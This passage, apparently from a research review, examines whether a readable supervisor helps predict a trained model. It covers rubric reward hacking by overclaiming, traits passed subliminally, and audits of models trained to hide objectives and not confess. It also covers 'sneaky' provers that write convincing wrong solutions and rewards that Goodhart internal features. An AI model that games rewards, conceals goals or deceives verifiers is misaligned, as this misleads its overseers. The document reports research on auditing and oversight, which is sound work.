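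Dropping about half the criteria slowed the decline. The stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% for full rubrics. The overclaim fraction fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Hacking continued, though, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for full rubrics. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

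The smaller gains may be due to chance, because nearly every result comes from a single run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model trained with half the criteria dropped was run twice. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while the model trained on full rubrics scored 23.2%. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, and science scores also improved at both smaller sizes.

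Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion could not keep rewarding the same behaviour. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the comparison for the 4-billion-parameter medical model used only the later run of each method. In that model's earlier runs, dropping criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

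These students differed even though the rubrics were the same. Yang and colleagues calculate that random dropping leaves the average push towards each answer unchanged, apart from a constant factor that cancels out when training rescales the scores. Dropping does add noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A reader who knew only which behaviours the rubric favours would therefore make the same prediction with and without dropping.

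### Repairing the rubric

If 90% of the weight rewards including things, one fix is to reward leaving things out. Ryu and colleagues tried this on medical prompts, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on the ordinary reward, the model's answers beat the untrained model's on only 3.1% of prompts. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised this to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing criteria about what to avoid raised it to 8.5%. These small gains suggest that the balance of weights is only part of the explanation, although a larger increase in weight might have helped more.

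A change to the formula worked much better. Ryu and colleagues had a judge estimate *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined it with the rubric score:

reward = 2 · precision · rubric score / (precision + rubric score).

An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.32, below the average of 0.5, so adding more material can't easily make up for low precision. The resulting model beat the untrained one on 68.0% of prompts, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195. Its rubric score fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. But the new reward is harder to read in advance because it depends on the judge's decisions about every sentence.

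Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before using it for training. They have a language model write bad answers that pass the rubric, then revise the rubric to catch them. They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and fully revised ones 77.1%. Rubrics revised using only the model's descriptions of likely faults, without written bad answers, did so 71.7% of the time. That version also skipped a check that the faults were real, so the lack of written bad answers may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that trying to exploit a rubric finds more gaps than reading it does.

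*MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the student's errors. Someone who wants to predict the student's behavior would need every version of the rubric, including those written during training.

Even the successful predictions are only about what the student writes, not what triggers it. A reader can tell from the rubric that training will push the student towards safety disclaimers, but not whether it will learn to add them whenever it detects a medical question or at the end of any long answer.

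## Planted traits: when investigators know what was taught

To test whether investigators can work out what a language model has learned, researchers can train a known behaviour into it, called a *planted trait*. Liu and Yang similarly planted the faults in their stroke models. The researchers then give the model to investigators who don't know what the trait is, and mark their findings right or wrong. They can also plant the same trait using different training methods to see whether the method affects how easily investigators find it.

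### One trait, many training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless traits in small language models. Some models give false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Others favour Italian dishes when suggesting food, and a third group brings up submarines in any military discussion.

The researchers started from two models with about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and used three kinds of training data. Demonstrations are replies that show the trait. Documents are invented texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that include the trait. A preference pair is two replies to the same question, one with the trait and one without, and training makes the model more likely to give the first. The researchers trained models on each kind of data alone and on each kind mixed with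 an equal amount of unrelated data. In a seventh version, they placed the preference pairs inside a far larger general training set, where they made up less than 2.5% of the examples. Including repeat runs and a second dataset for the submarine trait, they trained 61 models.

The researchers then used these models as teachers. Each teacher answered a set of questions, and the researchers trained students on the answers, always pairing an OLMo teacher with a Gemma student or the reverse. There were 96 students in total, including those of some untrained teachers, described below.

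A trait that appears more often is easier to find, so a fair comparison needs models that show it equally often. For OLMo, the target rates on relevant questions were about 31% for false cake advice (up from 3% before training), 12% for Italian food (up from 3%) and 80% for submarines (up from 21%). The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a trait were within six percentage points of the target. They stopped training each student when it roughly matched its teacher. On unrelated questions, the directly trained models in the main comparison showed their traits in at most 1% of replies.

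### Looking for a trait inside a model

The main tests used the difference between a model's internal states and those of an earlier version without the trait. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, which it takes as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one on a model that gave hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word. Szablewski and colleagues steered a model by adding the average difference to its internal states while it wrote, which may exaggerate whatever training changed. The *logit lens* converts an internal state directly into the words the model would be most likely to produce from it.

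*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal states and answer from that text. Szablewski and colleagues made this less of a problem by collecting the states on 20 prompts unrelated to the traits. The oracle described the differences, and a language model that didn't know the trait read the descriptions and guessed what training had changed. It made 240 guesses per model. In separate prompts, the same language model was told the trait and marked each guess right or wrong.

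| Models | Number of students | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All directly trained models | – | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 75 | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 24 | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 15 | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 36 | 5.6% |

The students showed their traits about as often as the directly trained models, but were on average 2.5 times less interpretable to the oracles. The drop appeared for every trait and both architectures, though it ranged from 5 to 55 percentage points. (The table omits nine students. One wrote incoherent text, and the other eight learned from submarine teachers that the researchers excluded because some of them gave away the trait in their ordinary replies.)

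Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a recognisable mark partly because its data is stylistically unnatural. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, in which the trait appears alongside the teacher's usual behaviour, so it may not pick up that mark. Szablewski and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also doesn't explain why the directly trained models scored only 10.8% when their preference pairs were mixed into general data, unless the mixing has a similar effect.

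The low scores are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn how a student works by studying its teacher's internals. Even when a student mentions submarines as often as its teacher, a method that finds the trait in one usually fails on the other. Even a precise description of the trait leaves out training details that affect how easy it is to find. When the researchers planted the submarine trait with newly generated data, the model expressed it about as often, but it was harder to find with steering and the logit lens. The order of the training data mattered much less, although they tested this only on the cake models, where the methods worked poorly anyway.

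The models are small and the traits are narrow. A preference for Italian food may leave different traces from a tendency to deceive, and a model with a billion parameters may be too small to show sophisticated deception. All the students also had a different architecture from their teachers, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop would remain if the architectures were the same.

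### Teachers that followed a written instruction

Szablewski and colleagues also made six teachers by writing the trait into the prompt instead of training them. One instruction tells OLMo to "weave a mention of submarines into your answer" whenever the user's message is about military matters or war. They collected the teachers' replies and trained 12 students on the questions and replies, without the instruction. This is close to a test of a transparent supervisor, but only the instruction is readable, and the network that carries it out is still opaque.

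The activation oracles did particularly well on these students compared with the students of trained teachers, so learning from another model's outputs doesn't always make a trait hard to find. The appearance of traits in unrelated replies is a simpler explanation for this result than the plain-text instruction. The prompted teachers showed their traits in 1.5% to 12.5% of replies to unrelated questions, and some of their students did the same, in up to 3.2% of replies. The oracles worked from unrelated prompts, where a trait that shows up this way should be easier to detect. Some of these students also revealed their traits in ordinary replies, so finding those traits didn't require examining the model's internals. Szablewski and colleagues consider the comparison confounded for both reasons.

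The investigators never saw the instruction, so even a clear result would not have shown that reading it helps. By the identical-signal argument, a trained teacher that wrote the same replies would have produced the same students, so any advantage of an instructed teacher has to come from its replies. For example, a model that follows an instruction may express the trait more crudely than one that has learned it, and a crude pattern may be easier to find.

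An investigator who read the instruction would probably name the trait at once, but she would also make some wrong predictions. Gemma's submarine instruction forbids the model from raising military subjects that the user hasn't mentioned, and gives examples of questions to answer normally. A student of that teacher still brought up submarines in a military context in 3.2% of its replies to unrelated questions. OLMo's cake instruction has an even more strongly worded ban on giving baking advice in answer to other questions, yet the prompted model gave its false advice in 2.8% of those answers. To predict these errors, the investigator would have to look at the teacher's replies as well as its instructions.

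A model can also pick up a trait more directly, by training on text that describes its own behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 traits, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained half of their 56 models on conversations that showed the trait, and the other half on 40,000 documents per trait, which described tests of a fictional AI model that behaved that way. They then trained all 56 not to confess.

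An AI investigator talked to each model, then listed ten guesses about its trait. With its best tool, which generates many openings for the model to complete, the investigator found the trait in 83% to 87% of runs on the models trained on documents. Its success rate with that tool across all models was 58%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Tools for looking inside the models raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models that were trained less strongly against confessing their trait. They made almost no difference on the models trained on conversations.

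These models had learned sentences that state their trait, so it isn't surprising that a text-completion tool brought out some of those sentences. Szablewski and colleagues also didn't match how strongly the models showed their traits. In the smaller experiment, where they did, no kind of training data was consistently the easiest to detect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Szablewski and colleagues crossed the two architectures to avoid subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a teacher prompted to favour cats can pass that preference to a student through lists of numbers. The student is usually a fresh copy of the teacher's model without the cat prompt. Researchers discard any of the teacher's replies that contain more than numbers, then train the student on the remaining replies, often about 10,000.

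Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry for a teacher whose trait comes from training. Suppose the teacher's weights lie at a distance ε from the starting weights, in a direction *d* of length 1, and that training on the unrelated data changes the student's weights by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

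‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d).

If the update is small and points even partly along *d*, the second term is larger and the student moves closer to the teacher. With ε = 1 and an update of length 0.1 at an angle of 60° to *d*, the change is 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.91. Under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject produces an update of this kind. Some of the weight changes that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also make it fonder of cats. (A prompt changes no weights, so the geometry fits prompted teachers only loosely.)

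The argument doesn't apply to models that started from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They ran thousands of variations on small Pythia and OLMo models and counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

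| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker without one. For Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

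Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model, but tuned the learning rate for each size of add-on and used up to a million examples. The trait passed at every size, and also when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues found that it also passed to a Pythia model when all the weights were trained. The effect is therefore not just an artefact of LoRA, but it depends heavily on training details.

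A planted trait can also be easy to miss. In one of the LoRA paper's tests, researchers used a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT while training it to love wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Feng found that a student's probability of saying "cat" rose steadily for about a thousand training steps before the word started to appear in its sampled answers, so sampling alone would have missed the trait during that time.

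### What a reader can learn from the labels

Someone who read the teacher's prompt would at least know to test the student for a love of cats. She could not learn this by reading the number lists, even though they must contain enough information for the training algorithm to pick up the preference.

Some of that information is simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In three Pythia models, the new lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, they passed on 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A statistician could notice the odd frequencies in the Pythia lists but couldn't tell from them that the preference was for elephants.

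The labels can be hard to inspect even when they mention the animal. A student that learns from a Pythia teacher's probabilities gets about 50,000 numbers at each position in the text. Tang and colleagues removed references to the animal from the text, but words related to it still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. A person who checked only the text would have missed them. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the training calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

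Knowing the teacher's preference isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. In the LoRA paper's experiments, students strongly picked up a love of eagles at some settings but didn't pick up a love of dolphins at all. Tang and colleagues also trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears either at the start or at the end. The two groups of teachers liked bears about equally, but those trained on documents that stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it. Predicting what the students would learn would therefore have required knowing how their teachers were trained.

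### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried a harder test, in which human investigators looked for a hidden goal. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even where those scores departed from what people want. They taught the model 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, whether or not it suits the dish (VentureBeat, *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

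The training had three stages. The model first read documents describing the biases, then learned to exploit most of them, and finally learned to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated these stages in modified form on a Llama model. The Llama version also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

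Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite extensive efforts. This is the most direct evidence so far that knowing the training signal helps investigators, but the successful teams had the weights as well as the data. A team with the data but no weights would have separated the two effects. There were also only four teams, and they may have differed in skill.

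Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents, which it can run many times from the same starting point. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents often fixed on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Both searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to winning, which suggests that the data helped the human teams succeed. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the results may not carry over to other models.

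The Llama replication shows how the two might work together. After the concealment training, simple questioning and prompting tricks almost never got the model to admit its objective. The researchers then looked for internal features that were unusually active in its replies. One was active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding an unnecessary decimal point or recommending a film. In the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue. But it was also active on the training documents that described the biases, which the researchers could see because they had the documents. They don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

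The game was also unusually favourable to anyone who searched the data, because some of the documents stated the reward models' biases in plain English. A developer whose reward model really is biased towards chocolate has only its scores and must discover the bias herself.

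## Rewards for being understood, and rewards read from inside a model

In the experiments so far, developers rewarded students for right answers, positive words or points on a rubric, and then tried to understand the result. They can also reward a student for being easy to understand. By the identical-signal argument, a supervisor affects its student only through the signal, so rewarding this quality is a more direct way to get an understandable student than relying on a readable supervisor to produce one.

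### Penalising networks that need large trees

Craven and Shavlik grew a tree to imitate a finished network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, instead trained the network so that a small tree could imitate it. They minimised

prediction error + λ · average path length,

where λ sets how heavily simplicity counts. To find the path length, they grew a decision tree that imitated the network's current predictions, and counted how many yes-or-no tests an input goes through before it reaches a label. If nine patients in ten go through 3 tests and the tenth goes through 13, the average is 4. A tree can therefore have a long branch for a few unusual patients at little cost.

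Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the penalty, and growing a tree doesn't provide that. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and used its estimate as the penalty. So the penalty for being hard to understand comes from a network that nobody can read, although anyone can check its estimates by growing the tree and measuring its path length.

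They tested this *tree regularisation* on the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV, among other data. At the same tree size, their networks ranked patients more accurately than networks trained with the standard penalties on large weights. The gain in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.1 for sepsis, at path lengths of 2 to 10, and 0.03 to 0.15 for predicting dangerously low immune-cell counts in HIV, at path lengths of 10 to 15. A network trained without tree regularisation could still be more accurate than any of these simple networks.

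The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. A sepsis specialist who read two of them thought it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used four measurements related to breathing. The tree for death in hospital, strangely, put some young patients with no organ failure at high risk and others with organ failure at low risk, which led to hypotheses about what the hospital records had left out. But for a smaller network trained on the same task, the tree matched the network on only 81% of cases. Some of the strange predictions may therefore have come from the tree alone, and running the network on such patients would show whether they did.

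One small tree can also fit a whole network poorly. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) describes an extension that uses a separate small tree for each of several contexts that people define in advance, which might be hospital wards.

### Training for accurate local explanations

Local surrogates such as LIME can be poor if the network behaves erratically around the input they explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks to be easier to explain in this way. For each training example, they drew *m* nearby inputs *x′*, fitted a linear model with weights β to the outputs of the network *f*, and added the remaining error to the loss:

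misfit = (1/m) Σ (f(x′) − β · x′)².

The training algorithm can work out how each weight affects this misfit, so the method needs no second network.

On house-price data, the average error of LIME's explanations fell from 0.14 to 0.057, and on wine ratings from 0.033 to 0.0025. Plumb and colleagues report that their smallest improvements were about 25%, though a few in their detailed results are closer to 20%. The networks predicted about as well as before, and slightly better on some datasets.

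Plumb and colleagues also checked whether people could use the better explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation showing how much each change should help. The 54 participants included in the analysis took an average of 8.00 steps with the specially trained network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the explanations for the specially trained network more useful, 11 found those for the ordinary network more useful, and 15 had no preference. Some of the 11 may have liked the ordinary network because unexpected jumps in its predictions sometimes landed in the target range.

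With either method, someone still has to examine the student. A person who knows the labels and the penalty can predict that a small tree will imitate the network fairly well, but she has to grow the tree to find out what it contains. Examining one student may help her understand the next. In a simulated task, Wu and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points under a strong penalty, and seven led to trees with exactly the same structure. The penalty also changes the network, so the explanations don't apply to the one the developer would have had without it.

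### A small verifier and a large prover

Language models can write out their reasoning, so developers can reward them for making it easy to check. In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

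Kirchner and colleagues then added a *verifier*, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the large model, the *prover*.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both. They then trained the prover, whose prompt assigned it a "helpful" or "sneaky" role at random. In both roles, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and returned both models to their original weights.

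Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward was:

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average earns 0.5. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, which is worse than the −0.2 that an incorrect solution earns for scoring 0.2 above average. The reward therefore prioritizes convincing the verifier over being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized correctness, and training went less well.

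OpenAI's summary uses one problem to show how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, the error was in the setup. The solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75.

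The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gained by training on correctness alone. In a test with 75 people, 45 seconds per solution and almost 16,000 judgements, people could check its solutions as accurately as the original model's. Verifiers from later rounds were also harder to fool, since new sneaky provers needed more training to beat them. An earlier pilot suggested that people found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch. But it had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

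Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half of the accuracy gain a *legibility tax*. They tested only one set of fairly easy problems, and the method needs the correct answers.

The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with empty phrases about "useful notations". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Poor tuning may explain some of this, but the results suggest that a supervisor can make a student's writing clearer if it is moderately weaker than the student. The verifier was itself an unreadable network, so the improvement can't have come from its transparency.

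### Readable working and the real method

A solution that people can check doesn't necessarily show how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify it, and they treat explaining the prover's reasoning as a separate problem. For example, a model could recall the answer 45 from a similar problem and then write three correct steps that lead to it, and the verifier would have no reason to give the solution a lower score.

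*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model that learns only to solve problems correctly and a second "translator" model that rewrites the solutions in a form that is easy to check. This is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy, but the text people read would then come from a model that didn't solve the problem. That matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the solver will do with an unfamiliar problem, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

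Tree regularisation has a similar limit, because the tree imitates only the network's outputs. For example, fitting a tree to the answers of the Clock and Pizza networks could not have revealed the difference between them.

### Working that a weaker model can use

Most reasoning models today learn from rewards for correct answers, with no verifier to encourage clarity. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied how useful these models' written reasoning is to a weaker model. They collected 84,396 samples from 12 open models working on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They left out the leading closed models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

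Their measure, *transfer utility*, is how accurately a small model can finish the strong model's reasoning, averaged over different cutoff points. The researchers took problems that the strong model had solved and gave a small model, such as Llama 3.2 1B, longer and longer opening portions of the reasoning. Suppose the small model gets 10% of problems right from the first quarter of the reasoning, 30% from half, 60% from three quarters and 90% from all of it. The transfer utility is the average, 47.5%. If the strong model skips steps, it leaves gaps that the small model can't fill, so the small model's accuracy stays low until late in the text.

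A strong model could also score well by stating the answer at the start. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only portions in which the answer had not yet appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A second measure records whether the small model's successes are spread evenly through the text or bunched at one point.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for transfer utility, and the correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the 12 models' overall rankings alone. Longer reasoning tended to be more useful, though length didn't explain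 the whole ranking.

They also tested whether useful reasoning is easier to supervise, by asking small models to judge whether reasoning was right or wrong. In maths, when a small model flagged reasoning as wrong, it was more often correct if the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9, both for errors the researchers had inserted and for errors the strong models had made. For the science questions, no such relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. This may be because a small model can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned.

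Scores from reward models, which rate outputs during training, had little relation to this kind of usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues took 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, so that differences in correctness could not affect the comparison, and scored the reasoning with three reward models. The correlations between those scores and transfer utility ranged from about −0.09 to 0.02. Training on such scores would therefore do little to encourage a model to write out the steps that a weaker reader needs. The study didn't train any models on these scores, though, or test whether people find the same reasoning useful.

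### A reward from internal features

A reward can also come from a model's internal states. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses such a reward to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking the claims in a long answer usually means searching the web, which would be very expensive to do for every answer during training.

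The researchers therefore bought a limited number of checks, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in answers written by a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 12B. They then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's internal states. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the student, which started as a copy of Gemma, is prompted to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

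During training, the reward probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the student's text, not those of the student itself. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but much of this fall did not come from changes to the student:

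| Source of the fall | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained student makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the answer improve what the student writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 13 |

The system also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the probes to choose among them. The original Gemma achieved a fall of about 30% with the same detection probes and its own corrections inserted, so roughly half of the headline figure needed no reward training. The trained student's unaided answers still contained about 63 checkable claims on average, so it didn't improve by saying less. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand to guard against this.

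This supervisor is only partly readable. A person can know exactly what the researchers trained the probes to detect without knowing what the probes respond to, because their input is the internal state of a 12-billion-parameter network. Prasad and colleagues looked at which words the reward probes weighted most. In successful corrections, these were mainly names and the relations between them, while in one failed correction, the probe gave more weight to punctuation. These weights give a rough idea of what earns reward, but they don't show how the student came to make fewer false claims, which the researchers say they cannot yet explain.

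### A robot with a higher reward and no more success

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a failure with a similar kind of reward. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal states of Octo-Base, a robot-control network, into features. Some of these features tracked the stage of the task and, in a small pilot, correlated with success. Without training the network further, the researchers generated several possible action sequences and had a simulated robot carry out the one with the highest feature score.

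This raised the internal reward well above what random choices earned, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. It succeeded in all four when it ran normally and in three with the researchers' manual sampling. Choosing sequences at random, or by the score of random features, also gave one success in four. With so few episodes, the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck, but there is no sign that a higher feature score helped.

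The Goodfire probes were trained on graded examples of good and bad corrections, which is very close to what the researchers wanted to reward. The only evidence for the robot's features was an association with success in a small pilot. An association found in a robot's normal behaviour may not hold among actions picked for their unusually high scores.

### Do the probes still work afterwards?

Critics object that training against a method for reading a model can make that method less informative, which could leave auditors without a tool they need.

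*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, reports that this didn't happen in its experiment. Prasad and colleagues moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained student and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The chosen corrections fixed or retracted about the same share of false claims whichever model the probes read. This was a single training run, and it tested only whether the probes could still pick good corrections, not whether the student had become harder to read in general.

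The evidence is less clear on whether the detection probe got worse. On the trained student, with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it flagged 56% of all the false claims. Its AUROC before training was 0.94, but in that test Gemini had marked where each claim began and ended, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Defenders of such training also argue that every reward imperfectly represents what developers want, and that only experiments can show which methods of reading a model remain reliable when used as rewards. The house-price study by Plumb and colleagues offers some support from a much simpler setting, since people found the network's explanations more useful after the researchers trained it to improve them. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious about their own method, acknowledging that their probes might become unreliable with optimisation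 beyond the 360 steps they trained for.

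## Measurements that would show that knowing the supervisor helps

The eight cases are hard to combine because researchers measured something different in each. In the first two rows of the table, "student" means the model they wanted to understand, even though it had not been trained on the simpler or more accessible model.

| Case | What was transparent | Was the student stronger? | What researchers measured | What carried over |
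|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for risk scores | The stand-in (a tree, regression or formula) | Often | Predictions, features used, planted faults | Most predictions, but reasons only when checked on the opaque model |
| Open models for closed ones | Nothing, since public weights are still unreadable | Sometimes | Answers, influential sentences, internal states | Many answers and some internal directions, but only part of the influence of each sentence |
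| Modular addition and distillation | The addition rule, but no distillation teacher | Not in addition, where the rule is never wrong, and seldom in distillation | Answers and internal steps | All answers in addition and many in distillation, but internal steps only partly |
| Weak models labelling for strong ones | The labels, but not the network behind them | Yes | Accuracy and shared errors | Some errors, and fewer in larger students |
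| Word-list reward | The whole list and formula | No common scale | Word scores read from internal states | Perhaps whether a word was positive, but hardly its score |
| Written rubrics | Criteria, weights and formula, but not the judge | No common scale | Rewarded behaviour and answer quality | The direction of several changes, but not their size |
| Planted traits | The trait, and sometimes the instruction behind it | No | Whether investigators found the trait | The behaviour, usually with fainter internal traces |
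| Rewards for being understood | The aim of the reward, but seldom the network that computes it | Yes for the prover, otherwise no common scale | How well a tree, a person or a small model could follow the student | Outputs that were easier to follow, sometimes less accurate |

When researchers examined both behaviour and what produces it, the behaviour usually carried over more reliably. This was true of the addition networks, the students of teachers that expressed a love of submarines, and the surrogates fitted to census records, which otherwise have very little in common.

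The rubric researchers predicted the student from the supervisor, while the word-list researchers tried to recover the supervisor from the student. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Both supervisors were plain text, and the rubrics were a fair guide to how the student would change, but a probe could find hardly any trace of the word list. Recovering the supervisor is harder because many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the failure to do so is weak evidence about whether someone who had the list could have predicted what the model would write.

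None of the eight cases in the table matches the engineer's spam filter, where a fully readable supervisor that makes mistakes labels data for a network that ends up more accurate. No one in these cases gave a group of predictors the supervisor's description and measured how much better they predicted the student's behavior. The 2025 auditing game came closest, but its successful teams had the model's weights as well as its training data.

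### Prediction gain

In the missing experiment, people or language models predict what the student will do on new inputs. All of them know the task. Some get no other information, some read the supervisor, some see samples of the student's behaviour on other inputs, and some get both the supervisor and the samples. The researchers then run the student on the new inputs to check the predictions.

Suppose the engineer tries this on 1,000 new messages, with these invented results:

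| What the predictor has | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 70% |
| The supervisor's rule | 78% |
| Samples of the student's behaviour | 80% |
| Both | 80.5% |

The rule adds 8 points on its own but only 0.5 when she already has the samples, so most of what she learns from it about the student must also be visible in the student's behaviour. Before training there is no student to sample, so the 8 points are a real help. After training she can collect as many samples as she likes, so 0.5 is the relevant figure.

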